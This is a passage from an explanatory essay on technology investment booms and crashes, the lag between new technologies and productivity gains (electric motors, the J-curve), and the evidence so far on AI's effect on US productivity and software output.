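| British railways, 1830s | Early main lines | Mostly unpaid calls on shares | Large, over decades | Crash in 1837, then profits for those who held on |
| British railways, 1840s | Much of today's network | Mostly unpaid calls on shares | Large, over decades | Down around 60% in four years, with low dividends afterwards |
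| US electric utilities, 1929 | Power stations and grids | Heavy in holding companies | Large, already arriving | Down about half in two years; some holding companies' shareholders lost everything |
| Dot-coms, 2000 | Fibre networks and a few strong companies | Heavy among network builders | Already arriving, partly from the internet | Nasdaq down 78%, with 15 years to regain its peak |

### How often does a boom end in a crash?

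Nearly all the episodes in the table are famous because they ended badly. Estimating how often booms end badly requires counting every boom, including the forgotten ones.

Greenwood and colleagues studied American industries from 1928 to 2012. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases the shares then crashed, which the study defined as a fall of 40% or more at some point in the next two years. The odds of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 points to 80% for those that had beaten it by 150 points.

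Selling after every boom would still not have paid much. The 21 industries that crashed returned −42% on average over the next two years and the other 19 returned +46%, so the average for all 40 was about zero, the same as the market's over those periods. Health shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. Even the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before they did. The sample is also effectively smaller than 40, because four of the 21 crashes were part of the 1929 crash and at least four more were part of the dot-com bust.

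Whole national stock markets crash less often after a boom. In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) studied more than a century of returns from over 40 national markets and found 72 cases in which a market doubled within a calendar year. In the following year, only three of these markets lost at least half their value, while six doubled again. Five years after the boom ended, about 15% had lost more than half their value, compared with 6% for markets in general, and 27% had at least doubled again.

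The two studies seem to disagree because they measure different things. Greenwood and colleagues study single industries, while Goetzmann studies whole markets, which contain many industries that rarely all collapse together. The studies also test for a crash differently. Suppose an index stands at 100 after a boom, climbs to 150 and drops to 90. Greenwood and colleagues would count that as a crash, since the index fell 40% from its peak. Goetzmann would record a 10% loss, measured from the level after the boom. The first study is more relevant to someone who owns only chip shares, and the second to someone with a worldwide index fund.

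Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the industry test with American data from 1871 to 1938 and got much the same result. Shares were flat on average after a boom, but they tended to move more in both directions, so both a crash and another boom became more likely. There is very little evidence for the American market as a whole, because prices doubled over three years in only 65 of the roughly 2,700 months they examined, and many of those months belong to the same few episodes.

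None of these studies would reliably detect a slow decline. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that their count could miss an industry that lost 20% a year for four years. It would be down 36% after two years, just short of their threshold for a crash, and 59% after four. Railway shareholders suffered roughly this decline between 1845 and 1849.

Sorescu and colleagues (2018) started from inventions instead of share prices. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, they tested for bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000. They found them in about 73% of cases, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). That makes bubbles look close to normal for an important technology. Both this sample and the 58 innovations that Goldfarb and Kirsch studied include only inventions that turned out to matter,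 so a list that included every promising failure might give a different rate.

Goldfarb and Kirsch were more interested in the exceptions. They found no speculation in insulin, which saved the lives of diabetic children, and no boom and bust in lasers or polyester. In their view, a bubble is more likely when nobody knows which business will profit from an invention, the public can buy shares in companies that depend on it, there is an exciting story to tell, and many inexperienced investors are in the market.

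Electric lighting provides something close to an experiment on how small investors affect bubbles. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with arc lamps in 1879, and the city's wealthy businessmen financed his company privately. Small investors had almost no way to buy in, and no bubble followed. In London, the public could buy shares in the same system through the stock exchange, where traders had up to two weeks to pay. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and the boom collapsed that spring. Parliament then passed a restrictive law with the help of the gas companies, and much of London had no electric light until the 1890s, years after New York and Paris.

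## Why do productivity gains lag behind a technology?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in *The New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had been buying computers for decades, yet labour productivity growth fell from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s for about a decade, and people who expect a lot from AI often cite this history as a reason for patience.

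Productivity growth slowed around 1970 for reasons other than computers, but computers then did surprisingly little to reverse the slowdown. One reason is that businesses had fewer of them than it seemed, and even a very good tool can't do much for a whole economy while it provides less than a tenth of what businesses get from their equipment. Computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990, according to estimates that the economic historian Paul David (2000) cites in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

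David thought the numbers did not fully explain the lag. He had argued since 1989 that businesses would have to reorganise before computers could help them much, as American factories had to do with electricity.

### Electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass 50% until around 1919.

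A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts from the shafts drove the machines. Owners built their factories on several floors around the engine, as History News Network describes. When they first bought electric motors, many kept this arrangement and used "group drive", in which each motor turned a section of shaft that served a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the factory still had its shafts, belts and awkward layout.

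The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. They could build single-story factories, with lighter walls because there were no heavy shafts to hold up. Materials moved through the factory faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the rest.

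*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) compares TFP growth in manufacturing before and after this change. Growth had been less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it was more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few lucky inventions are unlikely to explain the increase.

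Factory owners could have good reason to wait. Suppose a new electric factory costs $150,000 and saves $10,000 a year. If the old steam factory still works, the return on building the new one is under 7%, and the owner may sensibly keep the old one. But if the old building needs replacing anyway, which would cost $100,000, the electric factory costs only $50,000 extra, and the return on that $50,000 is 20%. Many owners therefore switched only when they needed a new building.

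Electricity was also expensive at first. Its price, after inflation, fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Labour then became more expensive, after war and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, after inflation, than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to use labour more efficiently. David and Wright conclude that both changes together caused the surge in productivity, so electricity alone doesn't explain it. Some other industrial countries also electrified but saw no comparable lasting rise in productivity.

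Forty years is far longer than most investors can wait. At a required return of 10%, $100 due in 40 years is worth about $2 today. But electricity companies earned money from the start by selling power for lighting and trams.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turned the idea of a costly reorganisation into a model that explains why productivity can seem to fall just as a useful technology arrives.

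When a company moves its ordering online, it takes staff off their usual work to build the software, write new procedures and train everyone. It pays the same wages as before but has less to sell, so it looks less productive. It is also building something valuable, which economists call intangible capital, but official statistics leave most of this out because accountants treat the cost as an ordinary expense. Once the new system works, the company sells more with the same staff and equipment. It then looks more productive than it is, because most of the intangible capital it uses isn't counted.

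Official TFP growth is whatever part of output growth remains after statisticians account for labour and capital. Hidden investment is missing from that output, and the capital it builds is missing from the inputs. Correcting for both gives:

true TFP growth = measured TFP growth + (hidden investment's share of output × its growth) − (hidden capital's share of output × its growth)

Hidden capital's share here is the income it earns divided by output. Early on, hidden investment might equal 2% of output and grow by 30% a year, while hidden capital earns 1% of output and grows by 20%. The correction for hidden investment is then 0.6 percentage points and the correction for hidden capital is 0.2, so true TFP growth is 0.4 points higher than the official figure. Years later, hidden investment may have stopped growing while hidden capital earns 2% of output and still grows by 5%. Official growth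 is then 0.1 points too high. On a graph, the error in official growth first dips below zero and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. The error disappears once hidden investment and hidden capital settle at the same growth rate.

The effect is easier to see in a whole economy. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year, then diverts 20 a year to unrecorded reorganisation for ten years, and afterwards gains 30 a year. Total hours worked stay the same throughout.

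| | Recorded output | Unrecorded reorganisation | Change in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| Years 1 to 10 | 980 | 20 | Down 2% in year 1, then flat |
| From year 11 | 1,030 | 0 | Up 5.1% in year 11, then flat |

An observer in year 9 would see a country that had bought a lot of new technology and become 2% less productive. An observer in year 11 would see a productivity miracle. Both would be misled, since the lasting gain is 3% and the country spent 200 to get it. (A real technology might also raise TFP directly, which this example leaves out.)

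The return on the reorganisation depends heavily on how long it takes. If the gain of 30 a year lasts indefinitely, spending 20 a year for ten years earns a return of 9.6% a year. The return rises to 20% if that spending is needed for only five years, and falls to 4.7% if it is needed for twenty. A delay lowers the return both because the gain comes later and because the country keeps paying in the meantime.

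An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and two other economists found that each dollar of computer capital went with roughly 12 dollars (give or take about 4) of stock-market value. In the J-curve model, most of the difference counts as hidden capital. On this basis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the gap. Research and development also creates a lot of hidden capital, but companies have invested in it so steadily that the two corrections nearly cancel out.

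These estimates depend on share prices being about right. If investors overpay for companies that use a lot of computers, as many did in the late 1990s, the method counts some of the excess as hidden capital. It is therefore not well suited to judging whether AI companies are worth their share prices.

The model also does not explain why productivity growth slowed again after 2004. Companies were making large hidden investments both before and after 2004, so correcting for them raises the growth figures for both periods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the slowdown remained after this correction.

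### Other causes of delay

Even a technology that needed no reorganisation would take time to spread. Suppose a tool raises output per hour by 20% wherever people use it. If its use grows tenfold in a decade, from 0.5% of all work to 5%, output per hour across the economy rises by only 0.9% in total. If its use then grows from 45% to 65% in another decade, output per hour rises by about 4%, even though use has grown by less than half. David makes a similar point about electric motors, which had their largest effect on productivity growth after adoption had passed the halfway mark.

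Averages also hide large differences between firms. A few companies may use a technology very well while most barely use it. Their success raises productivity across the economy only if other firms copy them or they take business from weaker rivals, as Walmart did in American retailing. Either process usually takes years.

Companies can own a technology without using it much. In the 1980s, many bought personal computers but used them mainly as terminals for looking things up on their existing central computer. Others used them to make documents look nicer. Staff may also spend the time they save on less valuable work. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company who saved time with AI but often spent it on other tasks and ended up working longer.

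Some tasks stay slow, and they limit the whole process. Say an insurance claim takes ten hours of work, of which four go on writing the report and six on inspecting the damage and checking the decision. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, then:

claims per hour of work, compared with before = 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10) = 1.56

The insurer completes 56% more claims per hour, a large gain but far less than tenfold. Even instant writing would raise the gain only to 67%. To do better, the insurer has to change how it inspects and checks, which may require new rules or new staff as well as better software. Until it does, faster writing may just lengthen the queue of reports waiting for approval.

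Finally, some real gains are hard to measure, which can make a technology look slow when it isn't. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma (2025) mentions free services such as search engines and chatbots, improvements in quality, and the output of hospitals and law firms. However, this lowers measured growth only if the share of output that goes uncounted is rising. If statisticians overlook 5% of output every year, they understate total output but still measure its growth rate correctly.

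### Delay or disappointment?

A lag doesn't prove that productivity gains will come, since a useless technology would also fail to raise productivity. In the 1950s, enthusiasts promised that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. Someone who argued in 1970 for more patience, because factories had needed forty years to benefit from electricity, would never have seen that promise fulfilled. David said the history of electric motors showed only that it was too soon to give up on computers, not that a surge in productivity had to come.

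He still deserves some credit, because he made the argument several years before American productivity picked up. The evidence for it remains mixed. Shops and wholesalers did reorganise, but much of the speed-up came from better chips and more computers, which don't require firms to reorganise.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *AI and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, considered false hopes as an explanation for the weak productivity of the 2010s, along with poor measurement and the possibility that a small group was getting most of the benefit. They thought delay was probably the largest factor. They were writing before ChatGPT, about earlier kinds of AI, and weak productivity statistics alone could not have settled the matter. Other observations can help:

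| What to look at | If the gains are late | If the technology disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Users' spending on training and new procedures | Large at first, then levels off as output rises | Stays small, or ends without a rise in output |
| Firms that reorganised, compared with similar firms that only bought the tools | Pull ahead within a few years | No lasting difference |
| Use after the trial period | Spreads to more tasks, and customers keep paying | Stalls or shrinks |
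| Inventions by other companies | New products and methods keep appearing | Few appear beyond the original uses |

The first row is the most useful because the J-curve model makes a definite prediction there. While hidden investment is growing quickly, it can explain weak measured productivity. Once that investment levels off, measured productivity should rise. If it doesn't, the training and new procedures were probably not worth much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that a technology that prompts little hidden investment is not a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions.

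Comparing firms fairly is hard because well-run companies are more likely to reorganise early, and they would probably have done better than their rivals even without new technology. A fair test has to compare firms that were growing at similar rates beforehand, or use firms that got the technology early by chance.

Managers' opinions are weaker evidence. Bove reports on a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of about 750 executives, who thought AI had raised productivity by more than researchers could find in figures such as revenue. The bank attributed the gap to output that had yet to arrive. The executives may also have been too optimistic, and the survey results fit either explanation.

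Even a successful technology can raise growth only for a while. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example. It made work safer and easier, but once every workplace had one, it stopped raising productivity. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept prompting new machines and factory designs, so its effect lasted longer. The microscope helped scientists make other discoveries. Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. But they point out that its gains must more than replace the fading gains from older information technology before overall growth can rise.

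### Could AI be faster?

AI is in some ways clearly easier to adopt than the electric motor was. Power companies had to build a grid, and factory owners had to put up new buildings. Most offices already have computers and an internet connection, so a new model can reach them the day it is released. AI can also help with its own installation by writing the software that connects an old database to a new system, drafting the new procedures and answering employees' questions about them. If this help cut the ten-year reorganisation in the earlier example to five years at the same yearly cost, the return would rise from about 10% to about 20%.

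David estimated that computers spread about as fast as motors had, though people had expected computers, too, to spread much faster. Computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, while the share of factory power that came from motors attached to the machines grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914. He warned that such a close match was probably a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that newer technologies always spread faster.

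Organisations will probably be slow to adapt to AI. A hospital has to decide who is responsible if an AI system makes a mistake, and a bank has to satisfy its regulator. Factory owners had to rethink their methods when their steam-powered plants eventually wore out, but an office can keep its old procedures indefinitely. AI also needs power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build. Sytsma cites a forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, to about as much as Japan uses.

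Rapid improvement in a technology can delay its productivity gains. David noticed that constant changes in personal-computer software kept people learning new systems instead of getting good at the old ones. A company that redesigns its work around this year's AI model may have to do it again next year, so some companies will prefer to wait.

If AI does spread unusually fast, productivity could look worse at first. Thousands of companies would be training staff and rewriting procedures at the same time, which would make the dip in the J-curve deeper than if they had adopted AI at different times.

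## Has AI raised productivity yet?

American productivity has grown faster since 2022, but most economists who have closely studied the data attribute little of the increase to AI so far. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster pace lasted a decade, people would be about 7% better off than at the old rate. That would be a substantial gain, though the speed-up of 1995 to 2004 was about twice as large.

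### The latest figures

On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Its first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so a 4.9% rate means output per hour rose about 1.2% in the quarter itself. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, up from the 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

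Quarterly figures exaggerate small errors. When statisticians find that companies produced 0.3% more than first thought, the annual rate rises by more than a percentage point, which is roughly what happened here. The figures also swing a lot from one quarter to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025 as well. Growth in the following quarter was only 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, down from a first estimate of 2.8%.

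A simple calculation shows how little one quarter can prove. Suppose productivity has either a slow trend of 1.5% a year or a fast one of 3%, and the quarterly figures scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. For someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely:

odds of the fast trend = e^(number of quarters × 1.5 × (average growth − 2.25) ÷ 9)

The 1.5 is the gap between the two trends, the 2.25 is their midpoint and the 9 is the square of the standard deviation. One quarter of 4.9% growth raises the probability of the fast trend from 50% to just 61%. Twelve quarters that average 3% raise it to 82%, but twelve that average 2.4%, which is closer to the recent American record, raise it only to 57%.

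The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to real data. (The San Francisco Fed is a regional bank of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.) The paper's "regime-switching" model assumes that productivity alternates between long spells of fast and slow growth, and calculates the probability that a fast spell is under way. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. The invented example also gave 57%, but only by coincidence.

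Such a model gives much more certain estimates for the past, because its estimate for 1995, for example, now draws on the strong growth that came afterwards. The bank's economists therefore reran it with data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already raising productivity. Both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity gave the stronger signal, as it does now, but the results did not show for certain that a fast spell had begun. People at the time had less accurate data and would have been even less sure. An investor who waited for clear proof might well have bought technology shares near their peak.

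The economists find the resemblance to the 1990s somewhat encouraging. But they compare the present with only one boom and don't report how often similar readings were not followed by one.

### More equipment or better methods?

Companies have been investing heavily in AI and data centres, so the San Francisco Fed thinks the gap between 57% and 21% is probably due to capital deepening, which raises labour productivity but not TFP. If so, much of the extra output so far is a return on investors' money, and that output has to cover the cost of the equipment before anyone makes a profit.

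Two other explanations require little new technology. One is that companies are making heavier use of capital they already had, as Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, argues, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason*. A hotel that fills 80 of its 100 rooms instead of 70, with the same staff, has higher output per hour without any improvement in how it works. Such gains are real but run out when the hotel is full. Tedeschi's examples also include busier AI chips, so some of this heavier use may come from demand for AI.

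Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the other explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He believes companies kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. If a company has 110 people doing the work of 100 and lets ten leave without replacing them, its productivity rises by 10%, but only once.

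Luck finds that output has grown about as fast since the pandemic as it did from 2013 to 2019, while annual growth in labour has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points. In the late 1990s, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. He also finds that the industries that had held on to the most workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. He tested six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and none predicted which industries would have a slowdown in hours.

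He reports that growth in capital has slowed too. This can be consistent with the San Francisco Fed's findings, because capital per hour also rises when companies add fewer hours of work. Either way, the San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

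Luck's explanation should become less convincing if fast growth continues, since companies can only shed surplus workers once. The third quarter of 2026 already looked somewhat more like the 1990s, though it too was a single quarter. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month.

### Did the industries that use AI speed up?

If AI caused the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed compared the 2010s with the period from mid-2022 to mid-2025. Labour productivity growth doubled, from about 1.2% to 2.5% a year, but a few industries accounted for most of it, led by retail, information, professional services and real estate. The weakest contributors, which together made up 64% of the economy, added nothing on net.

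Productivity grew faster in industries where more companies used AI, by about 2 percentage points a year for an extra 10 percentage points of adoption. But adoption accounted for less than 3% of the differences between industries in how much their contributions to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information industry, which uses more AI.

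One reason for the weak result is that the industries that use AI heavily were already growing quickly. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. They found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but that the trends in all three had been fairly steady over time. Tedeschi found that the high-AI industries were ahead before the pandemic. Their faster growth now is therefore weak evidence that AI has raised productivity.

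Syverson looked at the change in productivity growth instead, which largely avoids this problem. Growth rose more in industries that used more AI, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be chance. Retail weakens the correlation most, because shops became much more productive while using little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that leaving it out puts him on "thin statistical ice". Retail is also one of the largest contributors to the pickup, so an explanation that doesn't cover retail leaves out much of the pickup.

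The most favourable official study comes from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, compared the change in productivity growth after 2021 in AI-intensive industries with the change elsewhere. They find in their main model that AI raised productivity, but the result weakens when they choose different dates for the spread of AI. Their data also stop in 2023, when the tools were so new, and so few companies (4.4%) said they used AI, that it is hard to believe it had already lifted the productivity of whole industries.

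Timing is probably the best argument against giving AI most of the credit. Productivity growth picked up around mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, and Syverson notes that spending on AI was still small compared with the economy. Americans were starting more businesses and changing jobs more often as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper based mostly on analysis from June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

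### Has the harvest begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve model, is more optimistic. In February 2026, he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the US was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", in which earlier spending on AI shows up as output (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had still grown well, so Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the past decade.

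The official figure for 2025 later came out at 2.1%, still well above that average but leaving less growth to attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a lasting change. He has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. He could win even if AI caused little of the growth.

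His two co-authors on the J-curve draw different conclusions from the same statistics. According to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock thinks that any AI visible in the statistics is probably the older machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too young to show up. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where the US is on the curve. Tedeschi, less sceptical than his finding suggests, increasingly believes that the country has entered a period of fast productivity growth, to which AI has contributed.

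In the J-curve model, productivity gains follow a period of training and reorganisation. Most companies still seem to be early in that period, which is a reason to doubt that the gains have begun.

### What companies report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these companies, 69% used AI. Yet 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to their company's labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

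More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, they would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week. Other employees may use it more, and the survey defined productivity as sales per employee, which would miss gains that a company passed on to customers as lower prices. Still, a company where people hardly use AI has little reason to expect a large effect.

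The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%. That is less than half a percentage point a year. American executives expected 2.25%, or about 0.75 points a year, roughly as much as the whole pickup in US productivity growth since 2022. If the Americans are right, AI's effect will soon show up in the national figures. Executives know their own companies well, but nobody has much experience predicting what AI will do, and these forecasts predate the AI agents of 2026.

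Executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey were more positive about AI's effects so far. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This matters for national productivity because if a company uses AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from a rival, its own sales per employee rise but the rival's fall.

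### Writing code and shipping it

Gains look far larger in studies of single tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without one. In later workplace trials covering 4,867 developers, those using AI completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

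*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens to such gains. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared most of those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Some tools only complete the line a programmer is typing, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone.

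The study measured each stage between writing code and giving people software they can use. A commit is a saved batch of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, usually after someone has reviewed them. A release is a version packaged for users. The table shows the increase about six months after adoption:

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools together |
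|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

With all the tools, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Agents tend to write wordy code, so the line count exaggerates the gain, but the gain in releases is still smaller than the gain in commits. The 30% includes no separate effect from autonomous agents, because the economists could not isolate one.

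Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, such as checking and testing. Using the values that best fit the autocomplete data, and measuring everything relative to its level before AI:

output of a stage = (0.75 × (work arriving)^−3 + 0.25 × (human effort)^−3)^(−1/3)

Because the powers are negative, the scarcer input limits the result. A bakery with three times the dough can't bake much more bread in the same oven. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. If human effort stays the same, the formula gives 54% more files changed at the next stage, and repeating it through the last stage gives 9% more releases, close to the 10% in the data. Even an unlimited supply of code would add only 9.5%, so in this model autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gain possible from faster code-writing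 alone.

Interactive agents exceeded that limit because they also help with later stages. The gains grew as the models improved, and developers who adopted Claude Code early increased their commits sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the gap between writing code and shipping it may already be smaller.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so some of the increase may come from people adopting a new tool just as they start a busy project. As a check, the economists looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of interactive agents, so busy periods probably explain only a modest part of the effect. The data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, which could be where AI helps most.

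More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### From tasks to national totals

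Even gains that reach customers can look tiny in national statistics. Suppose AI speeds up a task that takes a quarter of an office worker's day, making it 1.4 times as fast. The worker saves about 7% of her time and can produce 7.7% more. If workers like her do a fifth of the economy's work and half of them use AI, national productivity rises by about 0.8%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.26% a year, less than the 0.3% by which statisticians revised output per hour for a single quarter of 2026. If the workers spend half the saved time on things of little value, the gain falls to about 0.13% a year.

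Experiments may also show larger gains than ordinary workplaces get. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants are often trained on the tool and told to use it, while many employees have to work out for themselves where it helps. Researchers also tend to choose tasks that AI can plausibly do, so a 40% gain in writing reports is weak evidence of how much AI would help a plumber.

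The way statisticians measure services may be hiding some of the gains. They often estimate a service company's output by adjusting its revenue for price changes. If a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many pages with the same staff, but competition forces it to halve its price per page, its revenue stays the same. Statisticians who miss the price cut will record no productivity gain, even though customers are getting twice as many pages for their money.

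## How large will AI's gains be, and how soon?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than 2. Many of the economists who made them use much the same formula but disagree about the inputs.

### The task formula

The formula treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. When AI makes some of them cheaper:

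TFP gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If a town spends 5% of its income on translation and translation becomes 20% cheaper, the town can buy everything it bought before with 1% of its income left over (5% × 20%). The saving is the same whether AI translates alone or helps a human translator, as long as the cost falls by the same amount.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, used the formula in 2024 to reach one of the lowest forecasts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his inputs. He estimated that tasks exposed to AI made up 20% of the economy and that companies would find 23% of those worth automating within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of the economy. He expected it to cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour is only 53.5% of their total cost, which brings the overall saving down to about 14%. Multiplying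 everything together:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over the whole ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion, also a Nobel laureate, and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got 6.8%, ten times as much. The last column of this table shows what Acemoglu would have found if he had borrowed just one of their inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with their figure |
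|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |

The exposed share matters most, but it only triples the result. The gap is wide because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher number for each factor, and the differences multiply.

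Acemoglu also expected the gains to fade. He thinks AI is good at easy tasks, and that workers will move on to hard ones in areas like healthcare and the skilled trades, where AI contributes little. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this with the reply of Anton Korinek, an economist now at Anthropic. Korinek thinks tasks range gradually from easy to hard, so models will be able to do harder and harder ones as they improve.

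### Which inputs have aged?

Events since 2024 have favoured Korinek on what models can do. Acemoglu took his 27% from experiments with early chatbots and his 23% from a study of computer vision, both done before AI agents were in wide use. The research group METR measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. As of mid-2026 that length had been doubling every several months, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three of four measures, and no acceleration on the fourth, since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

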